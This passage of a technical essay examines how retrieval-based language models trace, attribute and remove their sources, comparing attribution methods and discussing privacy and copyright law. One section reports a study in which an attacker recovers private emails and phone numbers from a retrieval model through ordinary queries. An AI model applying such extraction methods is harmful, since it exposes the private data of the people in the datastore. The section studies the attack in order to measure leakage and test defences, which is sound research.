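Min and colleagues are right if the question is which entries the system used. The log records each entry's exact contribution to each token, and it remains correct even when the search misses neighbours or the encoder is unusual.

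They are also largely right about deletion. A deleted entry can no longer contribute to any prediction, and the builder can compute the exact effect on a single token. But copies of the entry can hide this effect, and to measure it for a whole text, the builder has to generate the text again. A list of shares for each token is therefore not enough to support the claim in their abstract that the system provides "sentence-level data attribution".

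The objection is right about the retraining effect for any text used to train the weights. Min and colleagues avoid most of this problem for high-risk text by keeping it out of training. But the text they do train on still influences every output without appearing in any trace.

This could also matter legally. Some licences, such as Creative Commons Attribution, allow anyone to use a text as long as they credit its creator. Min and colleagues mention one reading of this requirement, that each output should come with a list of every source that contributed highly to it. A datastore trace could not list the sources that contributed through training. They left attribution-licensed text out of the training data for the model in their main experiments, which seems wise. The method offers "traceable use of the datastore" more accurately than "traceable output".

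### A test protocol

To judge how far to trust a trace, one can test a sample of factual claims from the system's own output. It helps to find the copies of each claim before running a deletion test, because the result is hard to interpret without knowing them.

1. **Report the retrieval share** of the name, date or number at the centre of each claim, along with the token the base model would have chosen alone. If it is the same token, the datastore may have been unnecessary.
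2. **Search for duplicates** of the passages with the largest shares, both in the datastore and, if possible, in the training text. Treat copies as one source.
3. **Delete and regenerate.** Remove all copies of the source from the datastore, write the answer again from the original prompt, and count how often the claim still appears. Do the same after deleting unrelated documents of similar size, to see how much the answers vary anyway. If the claim survives, it may come from the weights, the prompt or a restatement that the search missed.
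4. **Swap the encoder** on a sample of the datastore, and check whether the same documents still have the largest shares. On the same sample, compare the normal search with an exact one.

With greedy decoding, each prompt needs only one run before deletion and one after. With sampling, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. About 20 runs with the source and 20 without would usually be enough to detect a fall from 0.59 to 0.20, as in the theatre example. Detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.25 would take about 1,250 of each.

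## Comparing the trace with methods for ordinary models

Most language models have no datastore, so anyone tracing an answer has to look for its sources in the training text. Some methods estimate how each text affected the weights, and others search for text that matches the output. A few developers have instead trained models designed to be traceable from the start.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the retraining effect without retraining. They use gradients. The gradient of a text is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the model's loss on that text would rise if the weight increased slightly. Training on a text moves the weights against its gradient, so if a training text and an output have similar gradients, training on the text probably made the output more likely. The formula is

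influence = g_output · H⁻¹ · g_text,

where the two g's are the gradients and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. A high score predicts that the output would become less likely without the text.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the output's gradient is (2, 1), text X's is (3, 0) and text Y's is (0, 2). Without H, X scores 2 × 3 = 6 and Y scores 1 × 2 = 2. Suppose also that the loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Dividing by the curvature lowers X's score to 0.6 and leaves Y's at 2. X's score falls because the rest of the training text strongly constrains the first weight, so removing X would hardly change it.

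For a model with 7 billion weights, each gradient has 7 billion numbers and H has 49 billion billion. Practical methods therefore compress the gradients and replace H with something simpler. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions. GradSim leaves H out, TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices.

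Even compressed gradients take a lot of space. With GPT2-small and WikiText-103, *LoRIF* reports 575 GiB for an earlier method. LoRIF's own compression reduced this to 17 GiB, with less accurate scores. By comparison, a kNN-LM's compressed keys for the same collection take about 6.6 GB. For a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF's most accurate setting took 1,335 GiB, and scoring 1,000 queries took 14 minutes.

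### Weak agreement with retraining

One way to check the scores is to retrain the model on many random parts of the training text and correlate the predicted outputs with the actual ones. A correlation of 1 means the scores rank the outcomes perfectly. On GPT2-small, *LoRIF* reached 0.34 and plain gradient similarity reached 0.06. A variant of K-FAC did best, at 0.39, but took 20 hours for 487 queries. When the researchers removed single examples instead, LoRIF's correlation with the measured effects was 0.40.

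The same test included a method that compares the model's internal vectors, much as a kNN-LM does, but uses one vector for a whole sequence. It scored 0.01. Nearest neighbours are therefore probably a poor guide to which texts shaped a model's weights. A kNN-LM's trace doesn't depend on neighbours being a good guide to this, because the system computes part of its prediction from them.

Some of the disagreement comes from the retraining. Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) removed single examples from the training data of a small network and found that the effect was almost impossible to distinguish from this random variation. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero for individual runs and became good only after averaging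 over a very large number of runs.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. MAGIC, a newer method, instead saves the state of training at every step and works backwards through the whole run. Its scores still vary with the order of the training documents, so *Small edits, large models* (2026) ran it with several random orders. Saving every step is feasible when fine-tuning on a small set of documents but much harder when training on trillions of tokens.

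### Do the scores find the right texts?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by removing facts from the training text. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they took out every sentence that mentioned both places, and sentences that mentioned only one of them if that name was fairly rare. They trained one model with these sentences and one without, and kept only the facts that the first model got right and the second did not. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for the first model.

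At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact in a model trained on a mixed collection, and 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", apparently because the method rescales all gradients to the same length, which gives very short texts more weight. Results were better for some grammatical constructions, and for one of them up to 86% of the top ten sentences were of the right kind.

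A model may learn part of a fact from sentences that mention only Warsaw, so these percentages are not simply error rates. The retraining results fit that explanation. The Wikipedia model gave the right answer for roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported, and it got only 261 of those wrong when retrained without the removed sentences. It could apparently learn the rest from other text.

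Ordinary word search is often as good as these methods at finding sentences that state a fact. In an early benchmark, *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyurek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) found that BM25, a word-search method, was more precise than both gradient and embedding methods, although it had no access to the model. Later benchmarks give conflicting results on which is better. Yu and colleagues point out that these benchmarks all use different training text, queries and tasks, so nobody can tell which difference causes the conflict.

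The choice of method can also determine which texts get credit. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal vectors, vectors from a separate embedding model, and shared words. Across 1,000 documents, the rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated.

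Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% (chance is 50%) only when both methods came from the same family. Even that may overstate the agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each query. With a negative weight, a method that ranks documents in the opposite order would count as a good predictor. The study did not retrain any models without the documents, so it can't show which family is right. But a developer and a copyright owner could each choose a respectable method and get very different lists of sources.

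### Grouping documents by topic and format

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) judged the scores of individual documents too noisy to show which parts of a collection support which abilities. They studied OLMo3-7B, whose training text is public, and sorted documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. For each group, they averaged the TrackStar scores of up to 10,000 documents on four sets of test questions.

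Questions about everyday social situations drew on literature and writing about social life, while the other three sets, which covered science and academic knowledge, drew on technical documentation. Oddly, the group with the highest score for social reasoning was literature in the format of customer support.

To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues fine-tuned the model to forget the highest-scoring documents on a topic, and compared the result with forgetting random documents on the same topic. Forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly harmed performance more on the social questions. There was weak evidence of this difference on one of the other question sets and none on the remaining two. Fine-tuning a model to forget documents is only a substitute for retraining it without them.

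The whole project took about 37,000 hours on H200 processors and scored 5.7 million of the collection's 1.26 billion documents, or fewer than one in 200. It can suggest what kind of text a developer should add or remove, but it doesn't help find the source of a particular sentence.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that adding up the scores of the documents in a group does not give the group's effect, and that a broad category can hide documents with opposite effects. Adding up scores has the same problem in a datastore, but there the builder can delete the whole group and recompute the prediction without training anything.

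Removing high-scoring texts from an ordinary model's training data can have little effect on its behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried many attribution methods on fine-tuning data for an OLMo model, filtered out the examples linked to various habits, and retrained. Most habits, such as using bold text or telling users "your feelings are valid", hardly changed. The attribution scores may have been wrong, or the remaining examples may have been enough to teach the same habits.

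### Matching the output word for word

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, make no attempt to estimate influence. Their system searches a model's entire training text, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, for exact copies of parts of its answer:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text. Each stretch must consist of whole words and stay within one sentence.
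2. Keep the least common ones, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. A system that multiplies the overall frequencies of a stretch's tokens favours long stretches with rare words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and rank the documents with BM25 by how well they match the question and the whole answer.

The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. The system finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps even for trillions of tokens. Tracing an answer of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on average. The system runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 TB of solid-state disks. It doesn't need access to the model's weights.

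When a model writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace finds documents that contain exactly those words. The match is certain, but the model might have written the same sentence if any one of those documents had been missing. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it usually ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Every changed name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many programs.

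OLMoTrace would complement a datastore trace. A builder who has the base model's training text can use an index like OLMoTrace's to check within seconds whether a passage with a large entry share also appears in that text. If it does, the passage might still influence the model through its weights after its datastore entry is deleted.

### PRISM: predictions built from prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, changed the last step of the model. Their design, PRISM, learns a set of vectors called prototypes, and extra terms in the training loss pull each prototype towards groups of similar contexts in the training text. Before predicting a token, the model compares its context vector z with every prototype and keeps the closest few. It then writes z as

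z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r,

where each p is a prototype, each a is its similarity to the context, and r is whatever the prototypes leave unexplained. The output layer turns each part into scores for all tokens in the vocabulary, and these scores add up exactly to the model's usual output.

The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion weights and uses 32 of its 16,384 prototypes at a time. One prototype responds to contexts such as "aims to build a sense of" and raises the scores of *purpose*, *belonging* and *ownership*. A reader can therefore see which learned patterns raised a word's score.

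However, a prototype that adds 2 to the score of *belonging* and nothing to *humour* multiplies the probability of *belonging* relative to *humour* by e² ≈ 7.4. The resulting change in probability depends on all the other scores, so the scores can't be read as shares of probability. Each prototype also stands for many contexts, so linking it to a particular text requires another estimate.

Ley and colleagues make that estimate with an influence function restricted to the prototypes. Each training token used only a few prototypes, so the system can save a short record per token instead of a full gradient. On a model with 124 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, this method was 470 times faster than a variant of K-FAC. The fast version kept about 80% of the top-ranked texts from a slower calculation over the same prototypes. They have not yet compared the scores with retraining,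 so we don't know whether the faster method is also more accurate.

The design reduces the model's ability only a little. Compared with ordinary models trained on the same 10 billion tokens, average accuracy on seven tests ranged from slightly better to about 2.4 points worse. Perplexity was worse every time, for example 15.96 compared with 15.24 for the largest models on one collection. Training ran at 97% of the normal speed. But the model has to be trained this way from the beginning. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a finished model, the prototypes stayed much further from real training contexts.

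### DebugLM: training a model to name its sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each training dataset a tag and teaches the model to output it. The model sees every fine-tuning example both as an ordinary question and answer and in a second form, which starts with a special debug token and has the dataset's tag after the answer. Users who leave out the token get a normal answer, and developers who include it also get a tag.

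In tests on two models with 8 billion weights and five datasets, the tag was correct for about 96% of held-out questions. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, trained to recognise which dataset an answer resembled, scored 98%. The five datasets covered such different material that the classifier could distinguish them without any information about how the larger model had produced its answer.

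When Mo and colleagues turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice tests and allowed only a letter as the answer, DebugLM's accuracy stayed high, while the outside methods did far worse. A single letter gives an outside method almost no information, but DebugLM also has the question as input.

The tag is a prediction, like a citation that a model writes in prompt-based retrieval. A correct tag means that the question came from that dataset, but it doesn't show that the answer depended on it. The tags identify only whole datasets and don't cover the text that the model learned from before fine-tuning. They may be enough for a developer who has a bad answer and five possible datasets to inspect, but they would not help the owner of a single article.

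### What each method provides

Of these methods, only the kNN-LM gives the exact contribution of an individual passage, and only for the part of the prediction that comes from the datastore. For the part that comes from the model, the other methods give either uncertain estimates or matching passages that may not have affected the prediction.

| Method | Question it answers | Exact | Estimated | Missed | Cost |
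|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Which entries did the system use, and what would it predict without them? | Each entry's share of a token, and its deletion effect on that token | Nothing in the datastore's part | Influence through the base model's weights | A search for most tokens, and about 64 bytes of storage or more per stored token |
| Influence functions | What would the model predict if it had never trained on this text? | Nothing | Every score | Many joint effects of several texts | A gradient for every text, and often hundreds of gigabytes of storage |
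| OLMoTrace | Which training texts contain the same words? | The matches | The relevance of each document | Reworded text, and whether a match affected the output | The full training text, 40 TB of disks and about 4.5 seconds per answer |
| PRISM | Which learned patterns raised this token's score? | Each prototype's addition to the score | The link from prototypes to training texts | Influence through the earlier layers | Training a new model, with 1.7% more weights at the largest size |
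| DebugLM | Which dataset does this answer seem to come from? | Nothing | The tag | Individual documents, and all untagged text | Fine-tuning on two versions of every example |

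## Removing a source and checking that it is gone

Deleting a text from a datastore does not remove what the model learned from it during training. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley, a law professor, and Cooper, a computer scientist, consider it very difficult and perhaps impossible to remove information entirely from a trained model. They also warn that trying can damage the model's other abilities. A builder who expects removal requests therefore has to decide in advance which texts to train the model on.

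### Keeping contested text out of the weights

Min and colleagues designed SILO around this decision. They built the Open License Corpus, 228 billion tokens of text they judged low-risk, from 17 sources. They trained three models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on successively larger parts of it. Everything else, including text with an unclear licence, could go only into the datastore.

This table gives each model's average perplexity on 14 kinds of text, without a datastore. Pythia, the comparison model, learned mostly from high-risk text.

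| Training text | Tokens available | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain, mainly court decisions and old books | 31 billion | 29.1 |
| The same, plus permissively licensed software and related text | 100 billion | 17.3 |
| The same, plus text that requires attribution, such as Wikipedia | 228 billion | 16.0 |
| Pythia's training text | 332 billion | 11.4 |

The restriction does little harm on subjects that the low-risk text covers. On out-of-copyright books, the second model scored 12.5 and Pythia scored 13.1. On news, the second model scored 23.3 and Pythia scored 12.0, the kind of gap that the datastore has to fill.

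The split depends on the licence labels, which can be wrong. A court decision in the public domain may quote a copyrighted song, and a programmer may publish someone else's file under a licence they had no right to grant. Min and colleagues warn that some books in their corpus are out of copyright in the United States but not elsewhere. They also did not filter out personal information. A builder who receives a removal request should therefore search the training text for the work, even if the licence rules should have kept it out.

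### The Harry Potter test

To show the effect of removal, Min and colleagues used the seven Harry Potter novels and the second of their three models. They scored each novel with two datastores of 1.024 billion tokens, both drawn from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books. One datastore included the six novels not being scored, and the other included no Harry Potter novels.

| Novel | Model alone | Datastore with the other six | Datastore without Harry Potter | Pythia |
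|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 17.4 | 12.8 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| 7 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Average | 17.4 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 10.1 |

The datastore improved average perplexity by 4.5 points when it included the other six novels, but by only 0.9 when they were removed. The remaining gain presumably came from similar sentences in other fiction. The result was consistent across all seven books, so most of the benefit came from the series.

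Min and colleagues conclude that removing the novels makes the system much less likely to generate the one left out. Removal lowers the probability of a typical 50-token passage by a factor of some 200,000, from about 10⁻⁵⁶ (at a perplexity of 12.9) to about 10⁻⁶¹ (at 16.5), but both probabilities are so small that neither system would generate the passage in practice. By contrast, Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, given 50 tokens from anywhere in the first novel, continues with the next 50 word for word more than 95% of the time. They got it to produce nearly the whole book from a short piece of the opening.

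The test therefore measures how much of the series' names, vocabulary and style the system loses. It doesn't measure whether the system can still reproduce a deleted book, because the scored book was never in the datastore. It also compares two finished datastores, so it doesn't test deletion from a working index, and it doesn't check whether other books in the collection quote the novels. A more direct test would put a novel in the datastore, delete it, prompt the system with passages from it and see whether the continuations still match the novel.

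### When is removal "guaranteed"?

Min and colleagues write that removed data "is guaranteed not to contribute to any model predictions". This holds for the datastore entries, because an entry that the search cannot return has no weight in the formula. It holds for the text itself only if no other part of the system has used or stored that text.

A model can still reproduce a source deleted from its datastore if its weights were trained on that source. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, treated about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as private text and tried to recover them from several versions of a GPT-2 system. When the weights had been trained on the emails and the datastore also contained them, 656 of the 5,000 best attempts closely matched a real email. Replacing the whole datastore with one built from Wikipedia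 lowered this only to 561, preventing about one in seven of the reconstructions, because the weights could supply the rest. When neither the weights nor the datastore had the emails, the number was zero.

A deleted text can also affect the keys of entries that remain. Suppose a review quotes a paragraph from a novel and then continues in the reviewer's own words. The builder deletes the entries for the quotation, but the model computed the keys for the reviewer's next words while the quotation was in its context. A deleted text can affect the start of an unrelated document in the same way if the builder joined documents into one stream before computing the keys. Recomputing the keys for up to one context window after the deleted passage, without that passage in the context, removes this influence.

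Finally, some parts of the system learn from the keys. Faiss computes its cluster centres and compression patterns from a sample of the keys. If that sample is one million keys out of 103 million, a document of 10,000 tokens would supply about 97 of them. The document's effect on the centres is tiny, but it could occasionally change which list a search opens and which neighbour it finds. A trained memory has learned far more from the datastore, so it needs retraining.

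The guarantee therefore covers a text, and not just its entries, under these conditions:

- The text, its copies and its quotations were in the training data of neither the base model nor any other model that computes keys or queries.
- No copy remains in the datastore, the prompt or a cache.
- The builder has recomputed every key whose context included the text.
- The system contains no component that learned from it.

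A builder can check the last three by making a new datastore from the remaining text and comparing its predictions with those of the edited datastore. This takes time but doesn't require training the base model.

### A removal procedure

1. **Find every copy.** The source records identify the document's own entries. To find quotations and reposts, search the datastore's text and the base model's training text for long runs of the same words, and allow for small differences. When Lemley and Cooper compared Llama's version of the Harry Potter novel with their own copy, most differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. An exact search would break off at each one. If merging combined entries from several documents, lower the count on the surviving entry, and replace its key if that came from the removed document.
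2. **Block the entries at once.** A mask is a list of identifiers that the search must skip. It takes effect immediately and can serve as a stopgap for an index that does not support deletion. The system has to apply it before converting distances into weights. In the four-entry example, masking entry A correctly gives *Carmen* a probability of 0.287. If the system drops A only after computing the weights, *Carmen* gets 0.222 and the probabilities of all tokens add up to just 0.88.
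3. **Delete the data and rebuild the index.** This includes the compressed keys, any full keys on disk, the values, the saved copy of the text and the pointers between entries. A mask alone leaves the text readable to anyone with access to the disk, so it may not satisfy a legal duty to erase.
4. **Clear what the system derived from the text.** Delete cached neighbour distributions and saved answers, and retrain any network that learned from the datastore. Backups need the same treatment, or restoring one will bring the text back. Trace logs are easy to forget: they record the values of retrieved entries, which are words from the removed text. The log can keep the identifiers without the words.
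5. **Rerun the affected prompts.** The identifiers in the log show which earlier outputs used the removed entries. Generate those outputs again, and add prompts taken from the removed text itself. The old identifiers should no longer appear in any trace, and the system should not continue the removed passages word for word.
6. **Keep the text from returning.** Save a fingerprint of the document and check new material against it, so that the next update doesn't add the same text from another website.

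If the system still continues a removed passage, switching retrieval off will show whether the weights can produce it alone. If they can't, a copy probably remains in the datastore.

### What the datastore gives away

Anyone who obtains the stored tokens and their order can read every document without running the model, so a datastore of private or copyrighted text needs the same protection as the original files.

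Users can also draw text out through ordinary requests. Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could ask for completions and perplexity scores but could not see the weights or the datastore. They counted recovered personal identifiers (phone numbers, email addresses and web links) as well as emails that the attacker reconstructed closely:

| System | Perplexity on emails | Identifiers recovered | Close reconstructions |
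|---|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2, no datastore | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public GPT-2 with an email datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with an email datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

A private datastore and private fine-tuning look about equally risky in Huang and colleagues' results, although they conclude that the datastore leaks more. The datastore leaked seven more identifiers than fine-tuning but slightly fewer whole emails. Using both clearly leaked the most. Increasing λ made the system leak more, while retrieving more neighbours made it leak less, probably because no small group of entries then dominated the prediction.

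When Huang and colleagues replaced identifiers with random public ones in both the datastore and the fine-tuning text, the attacker recovered none, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. The attacker still recovered 16 to 23 identifiers, depending on the type of replacement, if only the datastore was cleaned and the model that processed the user's prompt had been trained on the original emails.

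This works because a program can recognise a phone number, but sentences that reveal someone's illness are harder to detect, and Huang and colleagues found no good defence for whole emails. Among their versions with any fine-tuning on the emails, the most private reduced close reconstructions to 54, but its perplexity of 31.57 was worse than that of the public model alone. A more useful version, with a perplexity of 21.12, still allowed 545 close reconstructions. For text that nobody outside the organisation may see, it is safer to limit who can use the system or to leave the text out.

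Copyrighted text raises a similar problem. Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO does not prevent the model from copying text from its datastore. A builder can add a filter that checks output against the datastore and blocks long exact matches.

### Does a separate datastore lower the legal risk?

In 2023, Min and colleagues argued that being able to remove sources from a datastore could help with legal compliance. US law allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work as "fair use", and they expected a court to view a system more favourably if it credits its sources and lets owners withdraw their work. They also cited the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data. A datastore can support all three rights without retraining the model. Min and colleagues did not claim that their model, SILO, removes the need for permission.

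The copyright argument looks weaker now, because American courts have been more favourable to training than many people expected. In 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, although one stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. In 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against fair use in a case about a legal search tool trained on a competitor's material. The court emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the question was still open in November 2026.

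Retrieval has also drawn legal objections. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) considers it separately from training. According to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, this is because retrieval picks out particular works to improve an answer, which is less likely to count as a new, "transformative" use when the answer summarises or abridges them. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, accepts training as fair use but not retrieval, in a brief described by Rijo (2026) in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. SILO's design is based on the opposite assumption. As of early November 2026, the judge had not yet agreed to consider the brief. These objections concern systems that fetch passages or pages, and a court might see a kNN-LM's token-by-token lookup differently.

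Lemley and Cooper address a more basic difficulty, which is deciding when a model's weights contain a "copy" of a work in the legal sense. They conclude that US courts will probably find a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. By that test, Llama 3.1 would contain the first Harry Potter novel but probably not *Sandman Slim*, another novel in its training text, because they could not get the model to reproduce it. Courts elsewhere have disagreed. A Munich court found that a model contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal, while an English court found that an image generator did not contain copies of its training images.

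Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that reconstructing a text from a model does not by itself settle whether the model copied it in the legal sense. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in several of these cases, and Cooper have some sympathy with this view as policy but doubt that it is current US law.

Neither side of that dispute helps the operator of a datastore. Lemley and Cooper treat it as well established that a book stored on a computer as ones and zeros is a copy, and a book stored as tokens is hard to distinguish from that. On their account, such a copy can infringe even if the system never outputs any of it, unless fair use or another exception applies. Moving a novel from the training text to the datastore may therefore turn a possible copy into a certain one.

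A datastore gives the builder an easier remedy. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on this ground. If the only copy is in the datastore, the builder could comply by deleting entries and keep the model, although deletion would not necessarily end liability for earlier use. The data-protection argument is also stronger, since a datastore makes it easy to correct or erase one person's records. But the same law requires builders to keep data secure, and the leaks that Huang and colleagues measured would happen before anyone asked for deletion.

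Min and colleagues suggest that owners could give separate permissions for training and for the datastore, and be more generous with the datastore because they can withdraw that permission. Wikimedia's brief shows that an owner may prefer to be more generous with training. The source record for each document should therefore list the two permissions separately.
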